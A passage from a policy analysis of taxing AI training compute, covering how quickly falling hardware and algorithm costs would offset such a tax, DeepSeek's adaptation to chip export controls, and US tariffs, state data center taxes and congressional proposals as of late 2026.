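Several results suggest that the three-month figure overstates how fast frontier research is speeding up. The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and didn't accelerate. A review of 540 solutions submitted by the models found none with a truly new component, though the human experts' solutions had none either. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but real research seldom comes with a ready-made score. The tasks also fit on one chip, and the models didn't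 have to decide which problems were worth solving.

The multiplier also leaves out the compute that the AI systems use to think. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. At the paper's price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the experiments account for at most $100 of that, and the rest paid for AI models' tokens. A tax on every operation would apply to that part too. (A human expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary, so a tax on AI researchers would have to be enormous before people became the cheaper choice.)

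### An offset time when the tax slows research

Cunningham and colleagues' model can be used to estimate how much a tax slows algorithmic progress. In their rough calibration, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. In the simplest version of the model that fits these figures, efficiency is proportional to the total research effort so far.

Research effort combines people and experiments, weighted by what developers spend on each. Nobody outside the companies knows how that spending is split. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so this example assigns the other two-thirds to experiments.

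If the research budget stays the same, a 100% tax halves experimental compute. Research effort then falls by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59. Over the first year, efficiency improves by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1)/1.59, which is about 2.3 instead of 3. With hardware improving 1.5-fold a year, falling costs have cancelled the tax when

1.5^t × (1 + (3^t − 1)/1.59) = 2

The solution is t = 0.59 years, or 7.1 months, compared with 5.5 months when the tax doesn't affect algorithms.

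The lag keeps growing for a while after that. Research effort still triples every year, so the yearly gain climbs back toward threefold, but efficiency remains 37% lower than it would have been. In the long run, the developer is 9.2 months behind. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption about algorithmic research | Offset time of a 100% tax | Long-run lag |
|---|---|---|
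| The tax has no effect on it | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Experiments are two-thirds of research effort | 7.1 months | 9.2 months |
| All research effort is taxed compute, because AI systems replace the researchers | 7.9 months | 11.1 months |
| Experiments are two-thirds, and their efficiency doubles every three months | 5.5 months | 4.1 months |

The third row may become more realistic. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. The last row assumes that the TasteVal trend continues and applies in full to frontier research, which is a lot to assume. If so, the gain in research efficiency would return the offset time to its original value, and faster progress would shorten the lag.

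The second row changes the earlier conclusion moderately. A 25% tax takes 2.0 months to offset instead of 1.8, and its long-run lag is three months. A tax of about 150% would delay a developer with a fixed budget by a year, compared with 350% if algorithms were unaffected. Even 150% is far above ordinary tax rates. The result would also change if researchers could easily substitute their own work for experiments, or couldn't do so at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this substitution and describe it as inconclusive.

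A tax that keeps rising has a stronger effect, because it slows the growth of research effort every year. If it rose fast enough to stop experimental compute from growing, only the number of researchers would increase, and the yearly algorithmic gain would fall from threefold toward 1.4-fold. The effective compute of frontier models would eventually grow about 2.2-fold a year, compared with 4.5-fold if the same tax did not slow algorithmic progress and 13.5-fold with no tax. But the tax would have to reach 200% after one year, 800% after two and 2,600% after three.

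## What developers did when compute was scarce or expensive

No country has taxed training compute heavily, so there is no direct record of how developers would respond. The nearest case is China, where US export controls have restricted developers' access to the most advanced AI chips for years. Some of these developers have published detailed accounts of how they coped.

### How DeepSeek trained on restricted chips

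The best-documented example is DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the links between H800s in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900, so the chips can spend more time waiting for each other's results.

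DeepSeek reduced the data its chips had to exchange during training by not splitting single calculations across several chips, and it scheduled the remaining exchanges to run while the chips were calculating. It also adapted the model, V3, a mixture of experts that sends each token to eight of 256 specialized parts. If those eight parts were in eight different servers, the token's data would have to cross the slower network between servers eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, which halved the maximum number of crossings.

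Two other measures would have saved money on any chip. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. In trials on smaller models, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit numbers.

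A tax on ordinary chips would give developers less reason to copy the routing limit, which mostly recovered speed lost to the slower links. It would make the mixture of experts and the 8-bit numbers more attractive, though 8-bit numbers wouldn't reduce a tax charged per operation.

### The $5.6 million figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on unrestricted H100s and performed about as well as or worse than DeepSeek-V3.

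The gap is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because Llama used an unusually large amount of compute. Epoch AI sees V3 as one more example of a long-running trend.

The $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but much of the public missed that caveat, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. *How DeepSeek Did It* lists salaries, data and failed runs as further omissions. Nobody has published the total. If final training took 10% of DeepSeek's research compute, the share that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in 2024, the whole compute bill would have been about $56 million. A 100% tax on all operations would then have cost DeepSeek ten times as much as the published figure suggests.

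### What DeepSeek says about its chip supply

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Zhao and colleagues, who include Liang, write that DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the actual number to just over 2,000. A tax would have to be 700% to cut the number of chips a fixed budget could buy by the same factor of eight. It's unclear whether DeepSeek would have filled the network without the constraints.

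A year later, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company acknowledged that its model knew less about the world than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs". It planned to fix this with more pre-training compute.

DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's. Training compute therefore grew about 2.3-fold a year over the 16 months between the two models. Epoch AI estimates that it grows fivefold a year for leading models.

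DeepSeek was also short of chips for running V4-Pro. At launch, it blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for the model's price and limited availability, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*. It expected the price to fall once Huawei delivered its new Ascend chips in large numbers.

DeepSeek's price fell at first. In April, it charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). In May, it made a 75% discount permanent, which brought the price to 6 yuan, or just under $1. In August, it raised the price to 27 yuan at peak hours and half that at other times (Caixin, 2026). The peak price was now higher than April's price. In November, users who didn't pay reported daily limits and found that DeepSeek cut off long conversations. *The great game of squeezing AI compute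 access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) attributes these restrictions to scarce computing power.

### Tighter limits in late 2026

The controls had large gaps. Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in data centers abroad, and many restricted chips reached China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips did so. The cluster that trained V3 would draw about 3.6 megawatts, if an H800 uses as much power as an H100 and Epoch AI's allowance for servers and cooling applies. The restricted chips would therefore draw at least 400 times as much.

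On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that requires licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing on advanced US chips abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) describes the possible effects on two developers, citing people familiar with their plans. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, but the rule could delay it until 2027. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have also warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

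Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a new version of an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times its size. If so, this looks like the response a compute tax might provoke, although Z.ai can't have developed the design in the few days after the rule took effect.

### The gap to the leading models

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between them and the best closed models roughly measures how far Chinese developers have fallen behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag for each major open-weight model as the time between its release and the date when a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests.

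| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, but only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. All the Chinese models in the table predate the November rule, so they can't show its effect. Amazon, whose chip supply the export controls don't limit, released a model that was further behind than any of them, so access to chips is evidently not the only thing that determines the lag.

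Other measures mostly give longer lags than Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate of its own. Barry puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune their models to them. Raschka notes that the closed models' lead is longer than any of these figures if companies reach high scores internally before they release anything.

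For comparison, the earlier formula for the frontier implies that a tax of about 140% would put a developer four months behind, and a tax of about 470% eight months behind.

### Two readings of the Chinese record

Scarcity may have made Chinese developers more efficient. Zhao and colleagues tie several design choices directly to the H800's limits. DeepSeek's later record is also consistent with this explanation. DeepSeek-R1, built on V3, was about four months behind the frontier in early 2025, and DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind on reasoning tests. Between V3 and V4, DeepSeek's pre-training compute grew 2.3-fold a year. If the leaders' compute grew fivefold a year, then to keep its lag from growing, DeepSeek must have gained about 2.2 times as much each year as they did from sources other than compute.

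However, "everything else" includes better algorithms and data, post-training on a scale DeepSeek hasn't disclosed, and whatever it learned from other companies' models. The leaders may also have fallen short of the fivefold trend.

The other reading is that scarcity held Chinese developers back, and that they would have done even better with more chips. Liang's remark, the gaps in V3.2's knowledge and Moonshot's forecast all support it. Both readings can be true, since a shortage can make a developer more efficient and still leave it behind where it would otherwise have been. The effect of a compute tax would depend on how much of the lost progress developers recover through efficiency, and working that out would require knowing what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips.

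Even good evidence of how developers responded to scarce compute might not predict how they would respond to a tax. Chinese developers have trained their models partly on answers from more capable American ones, a form of distillation. The Business Times reports that safeguards against this practice helped delay Z.ai's large model, even before the new chip rule. A tax would also have to slow the leading developers, who don't have more capable models to distill.

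DeepSeek also drew on published research. For V3, it adapted other researchers' method of predicting several tokens at once, and for V4 it adopted Muon, a training algorithm that outsiders had developed. If a tax slowed research everywhere, developers would have fewer such results to borrow. Chinese developers can also expect help from their government, which wants domestic chips to replace Nvidia's. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) think US chip curbs add to that incentive. A government that taxed compute to slow training would be unlikely to subsidize ways around the tax.

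Export controls limit the quantity of chips, while a tax raises their price. A developer with plenty of money can pay a tax and carry on. Under export controls, money can buy more compute only through smugglers or foreign data centers. Otherwise, the only legal way to get more effective compute is to use the available chips better. Export controls may therefore encourage efficiency more strongly than a tax that causes the same initial loss of compute.

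### Why efficiency can raise total spending

After DeepSeek's success, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. Epoch AI argues that they will spend more, for two reasons. Better algorithms make large training runs produce more capable models, so larger runs become worth paying for. Cheaper AI services also replace other things businesses buy, especially human labor. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek-V3's main innovations to keep working at much larger scales, so the companies with the most chips have reason to adopt them and then buy more chips.

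Whether spending rises as AI gets cheaper depends on how readily buyers switch to it. Computers' share of the US economy grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 as prices fell sharply, but it has since shrunk, possibly because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI expects demand for AI to take longer to saturate because AI could take over so much work. Pay for labor makes up about 60% of the US economy, and computing hardware about 0.6%.

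The historical evidence that efficiency increases spending on AI compute is weaker than it looks. Spending rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, so efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but investors might have been just as eager without those improvements. DeepSeek's experience in 2026 at least fits the argument. With very long texts, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as V3.2, yet DeepSeek ran short of compute and had to raise prices.

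The consequences for a tax follow from a simple model. Let p be the price of effective compute, and suppose that developers buy an amount proportional to p^(−ε). Their spending is then proportional to p^(1−ε), so it rises as the price falls if ε is greater than 1. The table shows the effect of tripling algorithmic efficiency while the price of an operation stays the same. Revenue from a constant-rate tax changes in proportion to the number of operations.

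| ε | Operations and tax revenue (before = 1) | Effective compute (before = 1) | Effective compute under a 100% tax, compared with no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 71% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

If Epoch AI is right that ε is above 1, efficiency gains increase tax revenue, and the tax reduces training more at any given moment. But training still grows quickly. In the last row, revenue triples while developers' effective compute grows ninefold. If ε is below 1, revenue falls while models keep improving. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to whether a tax is slowing AI development.

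Finally, if a 100% tax led to one extra doubling of algorithmic efficiency, as the optimistic reading of DeepSeek would suggest, the price of effective compute would return to its untaxed level. Developers would train models as capable as they would have without the tax, using half as many operations, and the government would collect half of their compute spending.

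## The tax rates that governments have enacted or proposed

Delaying frontier training by even a few months would require a tax of 100% or more, far above anything American lawmakers have enacted or put in a bill. By December 2026, two relevant taxes were law in the United States: a 25% federal tariff on certain AI chips and a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centers use. The tariff has so many exemptions that a company training a frontier model in the United States pays essentially nothing. The Virginia tax adds about 1% to the cost of computing.

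### The chip tariff and its exemptions

President Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, 2026, under a 1962 law that allows the president to restrict imports on national security grounds. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), sets a duty of 25% of the import's value, which the importer pays. The stated purpose is to get more chips made in the United States, which fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

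The duty covers very few chips. It selects them by memory bandwidth and Total Processing Performance, the export-control score that Epoch AI also uses to compare chips. A chip is covered if it scores between 14,000 and 17,500 and has a bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, or if it scores between 20,800 and 21,100 and has a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* concludes that these limits are meant for two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which most buyers had switched to by late 2025, score too high to be covered.

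Even an H200 is exempt if the importer intends it for one of seven uses, which include research and development, startups, government and US data centers. The proclamation defines a US data center as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A company building a giant training cluster therefore qualifies automatically, while the owner of a small one has to find another exemption. A tax meant to slow frontier training would exempt small clusters and tax giant ones.

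*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 and paid little or no duty on them. At the 25% rate, they would have owed about $36 billion.

The exemption may not last. Trump's proclamation mentions a possible second phase, with "significant" tariffs on a much wider range of chips and products that contain them, and relief for companies that invest in US chip production. It also ordered a review of the market for data center chips by July 1, 2026. The government had not published that review as of late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relays a report that officials might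 scrap the exemption. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and companies that don't build there should expect one, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

The exemption was still under review on October 23, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, opposes the extension. It calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building a data center, which implies that chips and servers make up about 62% of the construction cost in its model (15.6 / 25). That is close to the 60% share used earlier, at which a 25% tax on servers raises the cost of computing by 15%. A 15% increase is the most a frontier developer would pay if the government extended the tariff at its current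 rate, and it would pay less if its suppliers qualified for relief by producing in the United States.

Because the tariff is a percentage tax, it would at least rise with the price of servers. CCIA reports that the average value of a processing unit imported from Mexico rose by a factor of three and a half between 2019 and 2025, while the number of units fell by 9%. Over that period, a flat charge per unit would have fallen to less than a third of its original share of the price.

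### Fees on chips sold to China

The 25% tariff falls mostly on chips bound for China. In August 2025, Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the H20, a weakened chip, to Chinese customers if the government received 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief told investors the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had not published a regulation requiring it. Trump later asked for 25% for the more powerful H200.

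The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the new fee takes the form of an import duty. According to White & Case, manufacturers make the chips outside the United States, and to get an export license for China, a seller must first bring them into the country for testing by an independent laboratory. The import triggers the 25% tariff because none of the exempt uses applies, and the seller then ships the chips to China.

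If a Chinese buyer bore the whole duty, its computing costs would rise by up to 15%, by the same calculation as for servers. But the duty came with permission to buy chips that were otherwise not legally available, so the policy as a whole makes training in China cheaper than it would be under a ban.

Few chips had gone through this route by the spring, so the tariff can't have raised much. Nvidia confirmed that it had received a license in February for a small number of H200s and that the 25% tariff applied to them, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*. By May the US government had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reports that Nvidia assumed no data center computing revenue from China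 in its forecast for the following quarter.

### Electricity and sales taxes in the states

Virginia's tax is the first statewide tax in the United States tied to data centers' electricity use, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). Data centers pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years, and the state can collect at most $600 million a year, according to *Virginia Democrats Strike Deal to Temporarily Tax Data Center Power* (Particle News). Lawmakers agreed to the tax mainly to end a months-long budget dispute.

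The earlier example of an $8.3 million training run shows how small the tax is. The run uses about 7.3 million kilowatt-hours, so:

7.3 million × $0.011 = about $80,000, or 1% of the cost of the run

The tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour raises the electricity price in Epoch AI's cost model by 13%, but electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. The $600 million cap could lower the effective rate further. Data centers would reach it by using a combined 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of 6.2 gigawatts, and any electricity beyond that would add nothing to the total they owe.

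Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data centers, which was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. That is more than three times the most the electricity tax can collect. The Senate proposed a heavier charge on data centers' diesel generators, at $35 to $45 per kilowatt of capacity. Its finance committee expected the fee to raise $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028, twice the cap on the electricity tax.

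TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes this combination as a possible model for other states. The state subsidizes the investment, then charges for the costs that data centers impose once they operate. This may be reasonable local policy, but it makes little sense as a way to slow training, because it subsidizes hardware, the largest cost of training, and taxes one of the smallest.

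Other states are going further by repealing or narrowing their exemptions. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that this could raise the cost of new data centers by upwards of 7%. A sales tax of about 7% on everything that goes into a data center would raise the cost by 7%. If the tax applied only to servers, which account for 60% to 70% of the cost of computing, it would add 4% to 5%. So 7% is a high estimate of what repeal would add to the cost of training, and a developer would pay it only on equipment for those states.

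### Proposals in Congress

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has made the most detailed proposal for a federal tax. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), an August white paper, describes a tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centers in the United States. The revenue would go first to people whom AI harms economically. The paper gives the rate only as "low single-digit". Wyden released draft legislation on October 23, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

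Wyden's staff propose a way to tax companies that use their own chips, which Faivre and Cen say a percentage tax can't do. For operators with more than, say, $25 billion of data center assets, the staff would calculate minimum receipts by adding together part of the cost of the assets, yearly expenses such as electricity and wages, and a profit markup. The operator would pay tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher. The same rule would apply to a data center that sells most of its services to one very large customer, for example one that spends at least $2 billion a year on them, so it would cover every frontier developer that rents on that scale.

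If the rate were 3% and developers bore all of it, the tax would add about 3% to the cost of training, because the minimum receipts would roughly equal the price of renting the same computing. The increase would be somewhat larger for a company that runs its own data centers, since the markup in that price makes the tax base larger than the company's costs.

Wyden would also end several tax breaks for new data centers. The easiest to express as a tax rate is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full price of its servers from taxable income in the year it buys them. Without it, the company would spread the deduction over six tax years. At the 21% corporate tax rate and a discount rate of 8%, the delay costs the company about 2.6% of the servers' price. To make up for this, the servers would have to earn 3.3% more before tax. Since servers are 60% of the cost of computing, losing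 the break is equivalent to a tax of about 2% on computing. Wyden's package would then add roughly 5% to the cost of training, not counting the other tax breaks it removes.

In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a narrower bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which would only end bonus depreciation for AI data centers and require operators to report their electricity and water use. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year. That is 0.4% of the roughly $700 billion that Wyden's staff expect the largest cloud companies to spend on data centers in 2026. The amount is small partly because companies would still deduct the full price, but later.

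Leddy reports that Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a federal version of Virginia's tax in August, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The tax would come to $73,000, or 0.9%, on the same training run. Her bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would direct a fifth of the revenue to the federal fund for cleaning up hazardous waste.

Token taxes, such as the one in Representative Casar's bill, don't directly raise the cost of training, but they could reduce the money available for it. Suppose a developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on training and can't raise its prices. A 25% token tax then leaves it with 80% of its former revenue, so its training budget buys 20% less compute, as it would under a 25% tax on training itself. This is the upper limit of the effect, because developers also pay for training with investors' money and can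 pass some of the tax on to customers.

### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

At a news conference on November 20, 2026, Trump said that American companies that build data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", but he didn't give a rate. He also didn't explain how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start, and he said he hadn't yet told his own staff (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). His aim is to keep data centers and their jobs in the United States and out of China's reach.

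Trump announced a plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad, and singled out a planned data center in Finland. Google had committed 13 billion euros to computing infrastructure and related assets there, and Amazon had announced plans to invest 18 billion euros in Germany, partly in data centers (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*). It's unclear whether the tax would cover all data centers or only those built for AI.

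A developer that trains its models domestically would owe nothing. If Congress passed a high tax on domestic training, a levy like Trump's would make that tax harder to avoid by moving training abroad. Smuggled chips and developers' willingness to pay would still weaken both taxes.

### What a frontier developer pays today

A developer can pay a tax on compute and still be subsidized overall. For example, a developer that trains in a large new data center in Virginia pays no chip tariff, and the electricity tax adds 1% to its computing costs. The state's sales-tax exemption is worth at least three times as much as that tax across the industry, so it saves a typical operator about 3%. Bonus depreciation saves another 2% compared with ordinary depreciation. The developer's computing therefore costs about 4% less than it would without any of these special rules. Lawmakers would have to undo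 the subsidies before a tax could slow training there.

The next table shows what each levy adds to costs now and what it would add if lawmakers adopted or extended it and developers bore the full cost. The offset times come from the formula for a percentage tax, using the measured ranges of yearly gains in hardware (36% to 66%) and algorithms (a factor of 2 to 50).

| Levy | Status in December 2026 | Added to training cost now | Added if adopted or extended | Offset time if adopted or extended |
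|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tariff, extended to servers | Tariff in force; extension under review | 0% | 15% | 12 to 51 days |
| Virginia electricity tax | Enacted for two years | 1% | 1% | 1 to 4 days |
| Repeal of state sales-tax exemptions | Under way in several states | Varies by state | up to about 7% | 6 to 25 days |
| Wyden's package, with a 3% excise | Draft bill | 0% | 5% | 4 to 18 days |
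| Salinas's electricity tax | Bill introduced | 0% | 0.9% | 1 to 3 days |
| Token taxes | Proposed | 0% | 0% directly | None |
| Tax on data centers abroad | Threatened | 0% | 0% for training at home | None |

The offset time for a 7% increase is the natural logarithm of 1.07, which is 0.068, divided by the natural logarithm of h × s. With the slowest progress in both ranges, h × s is 1.36 × 2 = 2.72 and its logarithm is 1.00, so the offset time is 0.068 years, or 25 days. With the fastest progress, h × s is 1.66 × 50 = 83 and its logarithm is 4.42, so the offset time is six days.

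A 25% tax on the full cost of training, which nobody has proposed, would last longer:

| Increase in training cost | h = 1.36, s = 2 | h = 1.49, s = 3 | h = 1.49, s = 10 | h = 1.66, s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 25 days | 16 days | 9 days | 6 days |
| 25% | 2.7 months | 1.8 months | 1 month | 18 days |

The outer columns combine the extremes of two separate ranges, so the true value probably falls between them. The main exception is a shortage like the one in 2026, which can more than double the offset time.

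A developer that somehow faced all five of the taxes in the first table that raise training costs would pay about 32% more for its computing. Even then, falling costs would offset the increase in three weeks to just over three months.

### What it would take to raise the rates

A tax would have to be about 350% to delay a developer with a fixed budget by one year, or 150% if it also slows research. Virginia's tax would have to be at least 150 times as high to cause that delay.

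The quickest way to raise the tax rate on compute is by presidential proclamation, which doesn't require Congress. Trump set the chip tariff this way and could also widen or raise it. But a tariff applies only to imports, and his administration wants to exempt companies that produce in the United States. Developers would therefore pay less tax if the tariff succeeded in moving chip production there.

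In Congress, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, needs only a simple majority. A tax is more likely to qualify for reconciliation than a direct limit on training, because Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The same rule could be a problem for a prohibitive tax. A 350% tax on $700 billion of spending would raise about $2.5 trillion a year if companies didn't change their plans, but such a high rate is meant to change them, and a tax that few companies pay looks more like a regulation.

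Even a simple majority can be hard to hold together. EY (2026) quotes the observation that supporters of one bill, which is open to amendments by simple majority, need 50 votes to take it up, 50 to defeat every amendment and 50 to pass it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, which puts Wyden in line to lead the Finance Committee. Their bills will then get hearings and votes they couldn't get before. But Trump can veto any of them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* that Trump defended data centers at the same news conference.

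A friendlier president wouldn't be enough to bring high rates either, because the Democrats who write tax law aren't asking for them. Wyden's staff say that their proposals "will not end data center development" and present them as a way to pay for its side effects. If companies stopped building, the revenue for displaced workers would disappear, so legislators who rely on that revenue have a reason to keep the rate low enough that companies continue to build.

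Public anger about data centers is easier to find than public support for a tax on training. Rainey writes that voters in the midterms showed considerable hostility toward the rapid construction of data centers, and Deutscher reports that voters in several states approved ballot measures to limit it. These voters were deciding about buildings in their own states. Polls on data centers or job losses wouldn't show whether people want to make training more expensive either, since someone can object to a noisy data center nearby and still want better AI.

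If hostility to data centers grows, it may lead to limits on construction sooner than to high taxes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have already proposed a national moratorium on new data centers. Becker (2026), in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, contrasts this with Wyden's milder approach. A moratorium would restrict the supply of computing directly, and cheaper chips wouldn't offset its effect within a few weeks, although operators could still put better chips in existing buildings.

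The industry strongly opposes even a moderate tax. CCIA says that extending the tariff would put $900 billion of planned data center investment and 474,000 jobs at risk from 2027 to 2031. Its estimate of the yearly cost to the economy rose from $90 billion in June to $180 billion in October, partly because companies had raised their spending plans. For someone who wants to slow AI, these warnings are a reason to support the tariff. A loss of $180 billion a year would be about a quarter of what the largest cloud companies are spending in 2026, which is a large response to a 15.6% rise in construction costs. CCIA has an interest in a high estimate, and the share would be smaller if spending keeps growing. But even if the estimate is right, falling training costs would probably offset the tariff in about five weeks.

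## Measuring effective compute and writing it into tax law

None of these levies has a rate that rises as training gets cheaper. A government that wanted more than a one-time delay could index its tax to effective compute, but it would need a figure that a tax office can calculate and a court can review. It could publish one yearly efficiency factor for the whole industry, assess each developer's training results separately, or rely on test scores.

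### One factor for everyone

The simplest design copies the way governments adjust taxes for inflation. Each year an agency estimates how much algorithmic efficiency has improved and raises the charge per operation by that factor. Suppose the charge starts at 35 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, about a quarter of the price in the earlier $8.3 million example. A developer owes $3.5 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations. If the agency then publishes a factor of 3, the charge rises to $1.05. A developer who needs a third as many operations to reach the same ability still owes $3.5 million.

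The agency would estimate the factor from test results, which are mostly public, and from training compute, which companies often keep secret. The law would therefore have to require companies to report their training compute. A developer could dispute its own count of operations, but to dispute the factor, it would have to challenge the figure for the whole industry.

A common factor rewards developers who improve faster than average. If a developer's efficiency rises sixfold in a year when the official factor is 3, the tax it pays to train a model of a given ability halves. A university group that still uses last year's methods pays three times as much tax as before. Developers would also have a new reason to keep discoveries secret, because a method that spreads to competitors raises the next factor.

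The main difficulty is deciding what the factor should be. Estimates of the yearly algorithmic gain range from twofold to fiftyfold, so the tax needed to keep the cost of a fixed ability constant for one year could be anywhere from 200% to 7,400%. A company that wanted a lower factor could cite serious research, including Whitfill's argument that the standard threefold estimate may be far too high.

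The factor would also be late. Researchers can estimate a year's gain only after that year's models are out, so the agency would always be basing its charge on earlier progress. If the gain is threefold a year, a charge that is one year behind is a third of what it should be.

### Converting each developer's results

A tax office could instead measure each developer's effective compute with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to its training compute. The office would choose a reference recipe, for example the best published methods of 2024, train models of several sizes with it, and fit a curve such as

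L = E + A × F^(−α)

Here L is the loss on a fixed collection of text, F is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. A and α are constants. To assess a new model, the office would measure its loss on the same text and work out how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to match it:

effective compute = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

If a developer trained with 10²⁵ operations and the formula gives 4 × 10²⁵, it would pay tax on the larger figure.

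This design's one real advantage over a charge per operation is that the tax on a given ability is the same however the developer reached it, so a better algorithm doesn't reduce the tax. A better algorithm still saves the developer money on chips, but the tax no longer adds to the incentive to find one.

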